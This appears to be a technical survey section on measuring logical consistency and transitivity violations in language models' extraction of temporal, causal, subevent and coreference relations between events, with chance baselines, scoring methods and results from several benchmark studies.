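A rate that pools all the rules mostly reflects the common labels. In MAVEN-ERE, most temporal relations are BEFORE, so a model that handled BEFORE well could break every rule about BEGINS-ON without much effect on its overall rate. The conditional rate has the same problem if it pools the rules, because most of the chains in its denominator will be chains of BEFORE.

The global and conditional rates can differ greatly, as subevents show. An average article has 25 event mentions, which form 2,300 triples, but only three or four subevent relations. If a model predicts three subevent links in such an article and they form a cycle, the global rate for subevents is 1/2,300, or 0.04%, and the conditional rate is 1/1, or 100%. The global rate makes the model look almost perfect, while the conditional rate is based on a single case. A separate count for each rule shows both problems.

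### What to report

Sakhawat and colleagues recommend stating the prompt and parsing rules, and reporting coverage alongside accuracy on all pairs and on answered pairs. For violation rates, readers also need the transitivity rules and label definitions, the directions in which the researcher asked about each pair, and an explanation of how "no relation" was treated. Each rate should come with its numerator and denominator, and rates should be given separately for each rule where the labels are very uneven. For the story with "no relation" between B and D, it is enough to report that three of the four triples contained a chain implying a third relation, and that the model contradicted the implied relation in one of them and answered "no relation" in another. Readers can then calculate all four global and conditional rates: 25%, 33%, 50% and 67%.

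## Chance levels, random error and measures of the whole graph

A violation rate of 5% is hard to judge without knowing the rate a model would produce by guessing, or by making its mistakes at random. Simple arithmetic gives both rates when the only labels are "before" and "after".

### What guessing gives

Suppose a model chooses "before" or "after" by coin toss for each pair of events. Three events form three pairs, so there are eight equally likely sets of answers. Six of them match the six possible orders of the events, and the other two are the cycle "A before B, B before C, C before A" and its reverse. Random guessing therefore makes 25% of triples cyclic on average. Half of all applications of the transitivity rule also fail on average, because the third label is random regardless of what the other two imply.

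For whole documents, the chance of avoiding every cycle by random guessing falls as the number of events grows. Of the 2 to the power of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to label the pairs among *n* events, only *n*! contain no cycle. Random guessing therefore avoids every cycle 37.5% of the time with four events (24 of 64 label sets), 11.7% of the time with five, and about once in 400 attempts with seven.

In the clinic story, five of the six labels were right, but one of the four triples was cyclic, the same rate as guessing would give. So a single short text provides very little evidence about a model.

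The statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith counted the same cycles in 1940, calling them circular triads. According to *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix*, their test comes from sensory research, where people compare items two at a time and pick the winner. They turned the count into a coefficient of consistence:

coefficient = 1 − cyclic triples / largest possible number of cyclic triples

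The largest possible number of cyclic triples among *n* events is (*n*³ − *n*)/24 if *n* is odd and (*n*³ − 4*n*)/24 if *n* is even. For four events the maximum is 2, so the clinic story, which has one cyclic triple, scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. For 25 events it is 650. If the only wrong label in a 25-event article puts the last event before the first, it creates 23 cyclic triples, and the article scores 1 − 23/650 ≈ 0.96.

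A coefficient of 0 is the worst possible result. Random guessing averages higher, at 0.5 with four events and 0.12 with 25. Statistical software documented by the University of Tübingen therefore reports the coefficient together with the number of cycles expected from random choices.

Counting cyclic triples doesn't require checking each one. In a triple that isn't cyclic, exactly one event comes before both of the others. An event that the model places before *s* others is therefore the earliest in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples. In the clinic story, the model places A, B and C before two events each and D before none, so three of the four triples have an earliest event and the remaining one is cyclic.

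The chance level depends on the label set. With Allen's 13 relations, there are 2,197 ways to label a triple. Only 409 of these are consistent, a count obtained by adding up the entries in the composition table of Sakhawat and colleagues. Choosing among the 13 labels at random would therefore violate transitivity in 81% of triples. For coreference, a model that marks pairs as coreferent at random with probability *q* violates transitivity in 3*q*²(1 − *q*) of triples. This is 37.5% when *q* is 0.5 but only 0.12% when *q* is 0.02.

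### What random errors give

Now suppose that the true order is A, B, C, and that the model reverses each label independently with probability *e*. There are two ways to get a cycle. The model can get A–C wrong and the other two pairs right, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*)², or it can get A–B and B–C wrong and A–C right, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*). Together,

*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*).

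An error rate of 10% makes 9% of triples cyclic, and an error rate of 50%, which is equivalent to random guessing, makes 25% cyclic. At higher error rates, the share of cyclic triples falls again. A model that gets 90% of labels wrong also has 9% cyclic triples, and one that reverses every label has none, because the reversed labels still form a consistent order.

The same formula applies to a model that ignores the text. If the model takes the events in list order and answers "before" with probability *p*, the cyclic share is *p*(1 − *p*). If it always answers "before", the share is zero because its labels repeat the order of the list.

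A model that always answers "before" commits no transitivity violations and can still be fairly accurate. On Sakhawat and colleagues' narratives, this baseline labels 60.7% of pairs correctly. But its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all 13 labels, is only 0.058, because the F1 for "before" is 2 × 0.607 / 1.607 = 0.755 and the other twelve labels score zero.

### Are the errors independent?

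Researchers who have gold labels can compare a model's violation rate with *e*(1 − *e*), the rate expected if each label were wrong independently with probability *e*. If the model's rate is much lower, its errors are probably consistent with one another. For example, suppose a model moves the last of 25 events to the start of the timeline and otherwise gets the order right. This makes 24 of its 300 labels wrong, or 8%, but produces no cycle. Independent errors at the same rate would make about 170 of the 2,300 triples cyclic.

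DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the most consistent model in Sakhawat and colleagues' test, was wrong on 24.7% of the pairs it answered. For that error rate, the formula gives transitivity violations in about 19% of triples, but the model had them in only 0.12%.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the model chose among 13 labels and many of its errors were not reversals. The checked triples also came disproportionately from short passages, where the model was more accurate. Neither of these comes close to explaining the gap. When A is before B and B is before C, any wrong label for A–C is a violation if the other two labels are right. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 24.7%, this alone would produce violations in 14% of such triples. The model's errors therefore tended to be consistent with its other labels.

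A model can make coherent errors by following a simple rule. In the same narratives, the text mentions the later event first in 23.9% of the before/after pairs, so a model that always followed the order of mention would get about a quarter of them wrong without any violation. DeepSeek got 75.3% of its answered pairs right, and "before" would have been right for 59.4% of them, so it did more than repeat one answer. But its low violation rate doesn't show how it reached its answers.

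Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because independent errors can also produce fewer cycles than the formula predicts if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose a model gets A–B and B–C wrong 20% of the time each but A–C, which is further apart, only 5% of the time. Its average error rate is 15%, for which the formula gives a cycle rate of 12.75%. With independent errors, the actual rate is 0.05 × 0.8² + 0.2² × 0.95 = 7%, so a gap of this size is not evidence of coherent errors.

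### Satisfiable or not

Some measures use all of a document's labels together, as a graph with events as points and labels as arrows between them. The simplest is the share of documents whose labels are satisfiable, which the endpoint test can determine.

The share of documents with satisfiable labels depends heavily on document length. If a model gets 1% of before/after labels wrong at random, its labels will be satisfiable for about 97% of four-event stories but about 6% of 25-event articles. A document with one violation also counts the same as a document with a thousand, and a document with no labels counts as satisfiable.

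Human annotations are also an imperfect standard for consistency. *TLEX* (2024) tested 385 annotated texts from four collections and found that 123 (32%) were inconsistent.

### Subsets without a cycle

To compare documents of different lengths, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, fix the number of events. They draw random subsets of *K* events from a document and report

transitivity score = sampled subsets without a cycle / sampled subsets.

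In the clinic story, the score is 3/4 for subsets of three events and 0 for the only subset of four. When *K* = 3 and every pair has a label, the score is one minus the share of cyclic triples. Larger subsets give lower scores because each contains more triples. Checking them reveals additional contradictions only when some labels are missing and a cycle runs through four or more events.

The score needs its own chance level, which is 11.7% for five events because 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of pairwise labels are consistent with an order. Liu and colleagues say that *K* items have 2^*K* possible label sets, but this is true only for *K* = 3. For *K* = 5 it would give 32, fewer than the 120 possible orders.

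One of their three tests uses events from 70 stories in CaTeRS, a collection of five-sentence stories. Each of the 70 has at least seven events. They gave the model the events in no particular order and asked, for each pair, whether one event happened "temporally or causally later" than the other. The model had to answer yes or no.

Their program counts "no" as meaning that the other event came later, which can turn true answers into a cycle. Suppose a power cut ends before an evacuation starts, and a storm lasts through both. The evacuation did not happen later than the storm, and the storm did not happen later than the power cut, because in each case the two events overlapped. The evacuation did happen later than the power cut. From these answers, the program records that the storm came after the evacuation, the power cut after the storm, and the evacuation after the power cut.

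A model that always outputs "no" gets a perfect transitivity score, because the program queries each pair in list order. Liu and colleagues detect this problem with a separate measure, in which they swap the two events in the question and check whether the answers still agree.

Ten models from 2023 and 2024 had transitivity scores between 86.2% and 97.2% on subsets of five events when they answered directly. Phi-3-mini was the most transitive but agreed with the human annotators least often, on 60.2% of pairs.

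These results also allow a second check for independent errors, this time with two labels. Five events form ten triples, of which at most five can be cyclic, so even the lowest score, 86.2%, means no more than 6.9% of triples were cyclic. The models disagreed with the annotators on 26.5% to 39.8% of pairs, and independent errors at those rates would make 19% to 24% of triples cyclic, so the errors were coherent here too. A general preference for "yes" or "no" may be part of the reason. GPT-3.5, which had the lowest transitivity score, gave conflicting answers for a third of the pairs when the events were swapped.

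### The fewest labels to change

Another measure is the smallest number of labels that must change to repair the graph. In the clinic story, one of the six labels must change, and no set of four events with before/after labels needs more than one change.

If the true labels are satisfiable, the model must have made at least this many errors, because replacing every wrong label with the true one is itself a repair, and the smallest repair can't be larger. The model may have made far more errors. For example, if it moves the last of 25 events to the start, it makes 24 errors, but the labels are still consistent and need no repair.

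An isolated mistake also inflates this measure less than it inflates a count of cyclic triples. In the article where the only mistake is to put the last event before the first, 23 triples are cyclic, but changing one label removes all the cycles.

Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, even when the only labels are "before" and "after". Trying every order takes 24 attempts for four events and about 1.6 × 10²⁵ for 25. A faster algorithm builds the order up from subsets of the events. There are about 34 million subsets of 25 events, which a computer can handle. For larger graphs, a lower bound that is quick to compute may be enough. Each label belongs to *n* − 2 triples, where *n* is the number of events, so a repair needs at least as many changes as the number of cyclic triples divided by *n* − 2.

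With Allen's 13 relations, a program has to search over the order of all the endpoints to find the smallest repair. Sakhawat and colleagues gave a general-purpose solver up to 30 seconds per narrative. For each model and method, there were at most 9 cases out of 360 in which the solver did not prove that its repair was the smallest. Researchers should report such cases, because an unproven result may overstate the number of changes needed.

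### Scoring what follows from the labels

None of these measures uses gold labels. UzZaman and Allen (2011), in *Temporal Evaluation*, use the composition rules for a different purpose, which is to score predictions fairly when two sets of labels express the same order in different ways. Their score, temporal awareness, is the F1 of

precision = predicted relations in the closure of the gold relations / predicted relations

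recall = gold relations in the closure of the predicted relations / gold relations.

Suppose the annotators of the clinic story recorded only A before B, B before C and C before D, and a model predicts A before C and C before D. Simple matching would count A before C as an error because it isn't on the annotators' list. Temporal awareness counts it as correct because it follows from the list, so precision is 2/2. Only one of the annotators' three relations, C before D, follows from the model's predictions, so recall is 1/3 and F1 is 50%.

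A model could still raise its precision by adding relations that follow from its other answers. If it correctly predicts A before B and B before C but wrongly predicts D before A, its precision is 2/3. Adding A before C would raise this to 3/4 without adding any information. For the competition described in *SemEval-2013 Task 1*, UzZaman, Llorens and colleagues (2013) therefore removed redundant relations from both sets before counting.

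The result can depend on which relations the program removes. If A and B are simultaneous and both come before C, the program can remove either "A before C" or "B before C" as redundant, but not both. Tannier and Muller (2014), in *Evaluating Temporal Graphs Built from Texts via Transitive Reduction*, avoid this choice by comparing the events' endpoints and merging those that coincide, which makes the smallest equivalent graph unique. They also explain that scoring every relation in the closure would let long texts dominate the result, because the number of relations grows with the square of the number of events.

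All of this assumes that the model's own labels are consistent. *An Improved Neural Baseline for Temporal Relation Extraction* (2019) lists this as a requirement of the score. Neither UzZaman and Allen nor the competition paper explains how to score a contradictory prediction. The closure program that UzZaman and Allen use works only on graphs without cycles, and the algorithm that Tannier and Muller describe stops with an error if it finds a contradiction.

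A program that only applies the transitivity rule can give absurd recall scores. Suppose a model wrongly puts D before C, C before B and B before A in the clinic story, but correctly puts A before D. These labels form a cycle, so the program can derive that every event comes before every other. The closure then contains all the gold relations, and recall is 100% even though only one of the four labels is correct.

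Repairing the labels before scoring them can also affect the score. In the original clinic story, where A, B and C form a cycle, a solver can reverse any one of the three labels. One choice gives the true order and a score of 100%, while each of the other two gives 67%. Each choice changes one label, so the solver has no basis for choosing between them. Researchers who use temporal awareness should therefore state how many predictions were contradictory and what the program did with them.

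### How certain is a rate?

The triples in an article share labels, so treating them as independent observations makes a rate look much more certain than it is.

The usual solution is to resample whole documents. A program draws documents at random with replacement until it has as many as the original dataset contains, calculates the violation rate, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Sakhawat and colleagues do this for their scores and compare two models by resampling the same passages for both.

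The confidence interval can be much wider if we resample articles than if we treat triples as independent. Suppose that, of 100 articles with 25 events each, 99 have no violations and one has 23 cyclic triples, for an overall rate of 0.01%. If we treat the triples as independent, the interval runs from about 0.006% to 0.014%. If we resample articles, more than a third of the samples don't contain the article with violations, and the interval runs from 0 to 0.03%.

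Liu and colleagues set their sample size with a calculation for independent draws, up to a maximum of 1,000 subsets. This makes the score for a given set of answers precise, but a story with seven events has only 21 subsets of five, so a program could check them all. The main uncertainty comes from having only 70 stories.

Long documents also carry more weight in a pooled rate. In Sakhawat and colleagues' corpus, the 33 passages out of 360 that have more than 40 events contain 39.5% of all pairs and an even larger share of the triples. Reporting the average rate per document alongside the pooled rate shows whether a few long texts are responsible for the result.

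### Asking again

Resampling documents doesn't show how much a model's answers would change if it were run on the same document again. Sakhawat and colleagues ran each model once and note that this variation is unknown. This matters because a cycle may come from an error the model repeats on every run or from one answer that happened to differ on that run.

Repeating the questions can separate random errors from systematic ones. Suppose a researcher asks the model about each pair ten times and takes the most frequent answer. If the model predicts in all ten runs that the evacuation came before the storm, the cycle in the clinic story is systematic. If it predicts this in only two runs, the cycle disappears when the researcher takes the most frequent answers.

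The formula for random errors also applies here, with majority answers in place of gold labels. If the majority answers form a consistent order, and each single answer independently departs from them with probability *e*, the share of cyclic triples in a single run should be *e*(1 − *e*). A model that gives its majority answer 90% of the time would then have 9% cyclic triples from instability alone.

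Liu and colleagues found evidence of such a link. They had models reason step by step before answering, ten times per question, and measured how often the answers matched the majority answer. Models with more consistent answers also had higher transitivity scores on all three datasets. Step-by-step reasoning generally lowered transitivity. With it, scores on the event data ranged from 40.5% to 83.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models applied a slightly different standard in each comparison.

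The repeated runs need some source of variation. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model choose its words partly at random. At a temperature of zero, the answers may be nearly identical each time even if the judgement is unstable. Rewording the question or changing the order of the events is then a better test of stability.

Majority answers can also contain a cycle that no single run contains. Suppose a model orders all the events at once and gives A, B, C in one run, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third. Each run is consistent, but two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. Researchers should therefore report the violation rate for single runs as well as for majority answers.

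## Results on all four relation types

The claim that large language models break transitivity rules for events comes mainly from Wei and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 on all four relation types. Both models had low accuracy on 857 articles. Wei and colleagues also concluded that GPT-3.5 had failed to learn the transitivity rules, but they based this on only ten articles and did not count the contradictions in them.

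### Accuracy of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2

Wei and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 on the whole MAVEN-ERE test set, adding one sentence of each article at a time. Each prompt included either one complete annotated article or up to ten two-sentence excerpts as worked examples. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, on the training articles. The table gives each model's best F1 score with any prompt.

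| Relation type | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2-7B | Trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference (MUC) | 23.2 | 8.4 | 81.7 |
| Temporal | 12.3 | 5.2 | 55.8 |
| Causal | 5.3 | 4.5 | 31.6 |
| Subevent | 2.1 | 4.4 | 27.2 |

With its best prompt, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 8.0% and a precision of 26.8% on temporal relations. The average test article has 274 temporal relations, so GPT-3.5 listed about 82 per article and got about 22 right. Nearly all the subevent relations the models listed were wrong. LLaMA-2 had the better score of the two, 4.4, but only about 240 of the roughly 7,100 subevent relations it predicted were correct.

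More examples helped GPT-3.5 with some relation types but not others. Going from one excerpt to ten raised its temporal score from 7.1 to 12.3 but lowered its coreference score from 16.1 to 11.8. For coreference, a complete article worked best, probably because mentions of the same event are often many sentences apart and short excerpts contain few such links. Both models also output events that were not in the text, and sometimes returned random words instead of event numbers.

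Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten articles from the validation set. Its best scores were 21.9 for temporal relations, 10.6 for causal ones and 4.6 for subevents, compared with 14.3, 7.7 and 4.4 for GPT-3.5 on the same articles in the same format. The subevent scores mean very little because, judging by the recall figures, the ten articles contain only about 41 subevent relations, and GPT-4 found two of them with its best prompt and none with three of the other four prompts.

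### Transitivity in ten articles

The analysis of transitivity uses GPT-3.5's output on the same ten articles. Wei and colleagues read that output and found reversed orders and many omissions.

They illustrate the problem with an article about Garibaldi's 1860 expedition to Sicily. The model's labels put the expedition before the volunteers' sailing, the sailing before the Bourbon dynasty's rule, and that rule before the expedition. These labels form a cycle, and all three are wrong. In the gold labels, the expedition contains the sailing, and the Bourbon rule overlaps the expedition, so the Bourbons were already in power when the volunteers sailed. Reversing any one of the model's labels would remove the contradiction, but the reversed label would still be wrong.

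The only figures on transitivity are the "fixable" gains, the rise in F1 from adding everything that follows from GPT-3.5's correct predictions. For temporal relations, the gain was 7.40 points when the example was a complete article and 6.02 points with ten excerpts. The added relations would raise GPT-3.5's scores on these articles from 12.0 to about 19 and from 14.3 to about 20. This large improvement shows that GPT-3.5 failed to state many relations that followed from its own correct answers.

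Most of these failures were probably missing relations. Of all the temporal relations either GPT-3.5 or the annotators listed, GPT-3.5 missed about two thirds, while fewer than a quarter were false relations it had added. It also missed more when the events were far apart. Its temporal F1 was 25.5 for events in the same sentence and 6.9 for events at least five sentences apart. Some of these distant relations could have been inferred from a chain of closer ones.

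For causal relations, the gains were 0 and 0.43 points. The recall figures imply that the ten articles contain about 168 causal relations, of which GPT-3.5 found 7 with the first prompt and 17 with the second. With so few correct links spread over ten articles, hardly any would form chains to which the rules could apply, so the small gains don't show that GPT-3.5 handled causal chains well. Wei and colleagues give no figure for subevents.

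They also report no such analysis for LLaMA-2 or RoBERTa. Their abstract nevertheless lists failure to capture transitivity as a weakness of large language models in general, and they take this failure as a sign of poor reasoning. Their evidence shows only that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory answers about the order of events (how often is unknown), even when the prompt included its earlier answers, and that it often left out relations that followed from those answers.

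### Conflicts between labels for one pair

Chen and colleagues counted contradictions, but only between the labels for a single pair of events. They tested five language models on 500 pairs from MAVEN-ERE and 100 from Causal-TimeBank, a smaller collection of news articles. They left out pairs with no relation. The table gives results averaged over three runs, with one worked example and no rules in the prompt. "Inconsistency" is their Logical Inconsistency score, and F1 pools all the relation types.

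| Model | MAVEN-ERE inconsistency | MAVEN-ERE F1 | Causal-TimeBank inconsistency | Causal-TimeBank F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 18.0 | 54.0% | 19.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.1% | 21.6 | 58.8% | 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | 50.7% | 29.3 | 30.5% | 22.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 25.4% | 13.8 | 84.1% | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.6% | 17.0 | 26.7% | 11.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on each dataset | 6.4% | 56.8 | 36.2% | 22.2 |

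On MAVEN-ERE, Vicuna-13B was about twice as consistent as GPT-4 but less than half as accurate. It may have been more consistent because it gave fewer positive answers, since a model that answers "no" to every relation type has no conflicts, but whether it did can't be determined from the published scores. On Causal-TimeBank, Vicuna had by far the highest inconsistency, so the MAVEN-ERE result isn't evidence that it was generally logically consistent.

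Accuracy can also improve without much change in consistency. On MAVEN-ERE, GPT-4's F1 was 11.3 points higher than GPT-3.5's, but its inconsistency was only 2.6 points lower. With 500 pairs, each inconsistency score has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the difference in inconsistency could be due to chance.

RoBERTa's inconsistency was 6.4%, but the model had an advantage that has little to do with logic. Chen and colleagues trained it on more than 2,000 MAVEN-ERE articles whose labels follow the dataset's conventions, such as never giving a causal label to a pair labelled CONTAINS. The language models had only one example from which to infer these conventions. On Causal-TimeBank, where RoBERTa had about 110 training articles, its inconsistency was 36.2%, worse than GPT-4's.

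The Causal-TimeBank scores are especially weak evidence of bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues scored only temporal and causal labels there, and their constraints forbid combinations of the two only by convention, not because of what the words mean. If they applied the same constraints to this dataset, Vicuna could reach 84.1% without ever giving two labels that contradict each other.

The pilot study reported a higher figure, with 63% of ChatGPT's answers on MAVEN-ERE inconsistent. That test gave the model no worked examples and used 50 pairs, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

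### Training a language model on the task

Hu and colleagues largely closed the accuracy gap by fine-tuning Llama models on MAVEN-ERE. The version of their system, LLMERE, with the best overall score uses Llama-3-8B. It reached F1 scores of 54.7 for temporal relations, 36.0 for causal relations and 28.2 for subevents. The best RoBERTa-based system in their comparison scored 53.8, 31.8 and 27.9.

LLMERE's reported overall score is 29.2 points higher than GPT-4's, but the two models were not tested on the same set of articles. The GPT-4 scores are identical to those that Wei and colleagues obtained on ten validation articles, while LLMERE's scores come from all 710. The gap is too large for this difference to change the ranking, but its exact size is unreliable.

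LLMERE's training answers for causal relations and subevents include transitive chains that explain them. For example, a storm caused flooding and the flooding caused damage, so the storm caused the damage. A program finds these chains in the gold labels and keeps only those whose conclusion the annotators also recorded. This filter is useful because some of the rules for combining relations are unsound. Hu and colleagues take their rules from Chen and colleagues, but they conclude PRECONDITION from PRECONDITION followed by CAUSE, where the original list gives CAUSE. Even with the filter, the model may learn an invalid step that happens to give the right answer.

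In tests with Llama-2-7B, leaving out the chains lowered F1 by 0.7 points for causal relations and 1.7 for subevents. The model writes the explanation after its answer, so the explanation can only have helped through training. When Hu and colleagues put the explanations first, the causal score fell from 35.6 to 33.4, perhaps because the model made mistakes in the explanations and then relied on them.

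Hu and colleagues measured only accuracy, and a higher F1 doesn't show that LLMERE contradicted itself less often.

### Multiple-choice tests

Many newer tests use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score but cover only one pair of events at a time. Gong, Zheng and Hu (2025), in *EventRelBench*, assembled about 35,000 questions from seven existing datasets, split almost equally between the four relation types. GPT-4o got 57.4% right, the best result without extra training. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that they fine-tuned on similar questions got 60.0%.

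These scores are closer to chance than they look. The temporal questions have four options and the others appear to have two, so random answers would get about 44% right. Accuracy also varied a lot by relation type. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 answered 74.2% of causal and 69.1% of coreference questions correctly, but only 35.8% of temporal and 38.9% of subevent questions.

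ERNIE-3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered 20.4% of the subevent questions correctly. If each question had two options, random guessing would get about half right, so ERNIE must have systematically chosen the wrong answer. It may have reversed the relation, treating A as part of B where the annotators meant that B is part of A. A model that did this could be perfectly consistent and still score far below chance. Gong and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but no measure of consistency, so their results can't show whether ERNIE consistently reversed the relation.

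*From Single- to Cross-Document* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiGUE-Bench, the newest test of all four relation types, built from Chinese news. The table shows accuracy on 300 questions per relation type, each about two events in the same article.

| Relation type | Guessing | GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | Claude-4.5-Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 50% | 97% | 95% | 97% |
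| Temporal | 25% | 66% | 69% | 71% |
| Causal | 25% | 64% | 63% | 68% |
| Subevent | 33% | 80% | 78% | 83% |

These models do far better than guessing, even though Wen and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by removing pairs linked by words such as "because" or "afterward" and favouring pairs that models such as GPT-4o had got wrong. The scores can't be compared directly with the F1 scores on MAVEN-ERE, where a model has to find the related pairs among hundreds of unrelated ones. Newer models have come out since and may do better.

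The labels warrant some caution because language models produced them. The models checked each label against logical constraints, and a stronger model, such as Claude-4.5-Opus, decided the cases where three others disagreed. Claude-4.5-Opus also scores highest on three of the four relation types in the table, and its role in the labelling may have raised its scores. A manual check of 100 labels found 82% correct, but Wen and colleagues then reviewed every question in the final test by hand.

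They also used transitivity to create labels for events in different articles. If two articles mention the same event, and that event causes another, the program records the causal link for both mentions. The rule is valid, but one wrong coreference link can produce several wrong causal labels. A model that judged the causal relation correctly would then lose points.

In another MiGUE-Bench task, the model reads several articles and picks the longest valid causal chains from four to six options. Some wrong options put the events in an impossible order, and others leave out part of a chain. Claude-4.5-Opus got 58% right, GPT-5.2-Pro 44% and Gemini-3-Pro 22%. A model would contradict itself if it chose both a correct chain and the same chain in another order, but Wen and colleagues report only accuracy. In a separate task, the model ranks events by when they start and again by when they end.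 Any two such rankings can both be true, so this format makes temporal contradictions impossible.

Two other studies each tested recent models on a single relation type. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, found that AI had seven times the recall of a simple word-matching method at event coreference in news, but was far from replacing experts. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports F1 scores of about 0.5 on causal relations for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

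In the causal dataset, 90.4% of the correct graphs contain feedback cycles, so a program can't find a model's errors simply by counting cycles. A model that reproduced those graphs perfectly would also produce cycles. The models did about equally well on graphs with and without cycles.

### Counts of contradictions outside temporal order

*Cascading Large Language Models for Salient Event Graph Generation* (2024) comes closest to a count of transitivity violations for mixed relation types. Language models turned documents into graphs of their main events, and a program searched the graphs for cycles. The relations all run in one direction only, and the prompt prohibited cycles. About 10% of GPT-3.5's graphs contained a cycle. The rates were low for GPT-4 and Mixtral, and Llama 3 produced no cycles in three runs over the test set.

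The paper interprets Llama 3's lack of cycles as remarkable understanding of the rules, but we would also expect no cycles from a model that lists few relations or always follows the order of the text. The count is per document, so it doesn't show how many cycles involved causal links or subevents. Still, other models available in 2024 produced far fewer contradictions than GPT-3.5 under the same instructions, which is evidence against treating GPT-3.5's contradictions as typical of language models.

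For coreference, Pauk and Pacheco counted transitivity violations between mentions of people and things, not events. On OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated texts, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced from about 15,000 to 48,000 violations, depending on the model and how it was prompted. Setups with fewer violations tended to give better answers. The two with the fewest had the two highest F1 scores, 0.834 and 0.815, and the one with the most had the lowest, 0.397. But the number of violations was a poor guide to the quality of the answers, since two setups with almost the same number, 24,928 and 25,872, had F1 scores of 0.801 and 0.506.

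No one seems to have published a count of causal or subevent violations in current models. Sakhawat and colleagues counted violations in models from 2026, but only for temporal relations. Such a count would need many more articles than a temporal one, because the average MAVEN-ERE article has about 13 causal relations and three or four subevent relations, compared with more than 270 temporal ones. Even a model that found every causal and subevent relation would produce few chains per article to check.

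## Results on temporal relations

The most detailed counts of contradictions in recent models come from Sakhawat and colleagues, who studied the order of events in time. They had five models fill in a grid of Allen relations for each of 360 narratives.

### Five models and 360 narratives

Sakhawat and colleagues wrote the passages themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Most are personal stories set in Bangladesh, and the rest include engineering timelines and literary pieces with flashbacks. A typical passage has 241 words and 17 events, and the largest has 78 events. The passages contain 101,880 pairs of events in total. Only 22 passages mention a year or a day of the month, so a model can rarely order events by comparing dates.

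The models were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen3.7-Flash and Mistral-Nemo. All except Mistral-Nemo could reason before answering, with reasoning set to medium. The prompt contained the passage, a list of its events and a one-line definition of each relation.

Sakhawat and colleagues fixed the prompt, gold labels, parser, main measure and seven predictions before querying any model. This makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, although they kept the record of these choices themselves and no outside party confirmed its date. Several predictions failed, including that most errors would be near misses, with only one of the four endpoint comparisons wrong. Near misses made up 24% to 33% of the errors.

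The main measure was macro-F1 over all pairs, with blanks counted as wrong. DeepSeek scored 0.270, GPT-6-Luna 0.215, Gemini 0.128 and Qwen 0.119, compared with 0.058 for always answering "before". Mistral-Nemo scored 0.003 because only 2.4% of its cells were usable.

### How often the models contradicted themselves

The table shows the consistency results and, for comparison, accuracy on answered pairs. A grid counts as complete if the model labelled every pair in at least the scored direction.

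| Model | Converse violations | Satisfiable complete grids | Violated triples | Contradicted answers | Accuracy on answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 212 of 242 (88%) | 0.12% | 0.9% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4% | 138 of 222 (62%) | 2.83% | 12.0% | 72.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3% | 68 of 207 (33%) | 3.08% | 11.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6% | 19 of 114 (17%) | 6.76% | 21.3% | 58.5% |
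| Mistral-Nemo | 90.1% | 1 of 4 | 56.26% | 34.0% | 4.9% |

Mistral-Nemo's converse violation rate is close to chance. If a model picked among the 13 labels at random, its two answers about a pair would fail to match 12 times out of 13, or 92% of the time. The other four models had far lower rates.

When two answers violate the converse relation, at least one of them is wrong. Qwen's violation rate of 37.6% therefore means that at least 18.8% of its answers across all the tested pairs were wrong, which can be calculated without gold labels. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.15%, far below its real error rate of about 25%.

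The share of violated triples is a poor guide to which model is more accurate. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini had similar shares of violated triples and contradicted answers, but GPT-6-Luna was 16 points more accurate. The models did not all answer the same pairs, so a fairer comparison uses the 22,665 pairs that all four usable models answered. On those, DeepSeek got 80.5% right, GPT-6-Luna 78.6%, Qwen 64.2% and Gemini 61.4%. Qwen was slightly more accurate than Gemini despite having more than twice as many violated triples. Always answering "before" would have scored 61.5% on the same pairs with no violations.

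The percentages of satisfiable grids are also hard to compare. DeepSeek's 88% is close to the 91% for the gold labels, but the models mostly completed the grids of shorter passages, while the gold figure includes all the long ones.

It is not clear why DeepSeek was so consistent. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain it. DeepSeek wrote the most text (7.5 million tokens, most of it reasoning), but Qwen wrote 5.3 million and was far less consistent than GPT-6-Luna, which wrote 1.9 million. DeepSeek may also have filled in the second half of each grid by inverting the first, which would explain its low rate of converse violations but not its low rate of violated triples.

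Some converse violations may come from confusing the symbols rather than the events. Gemini's two answers did not match for 51% of the pairs with the gold label "finishes", compared with 15% of those labelled "before". The symbols for "finishes" and its converse are "f" and "fi", which are easier to mix up than "<" and ">".

### Rows with one symbol too many

Sakhawat and colleagues committed in advance to a strict parser that rejects any row of the wrong length. In a passage with 17 events, one stray symbol therefore makes the parser discard 16 labels.

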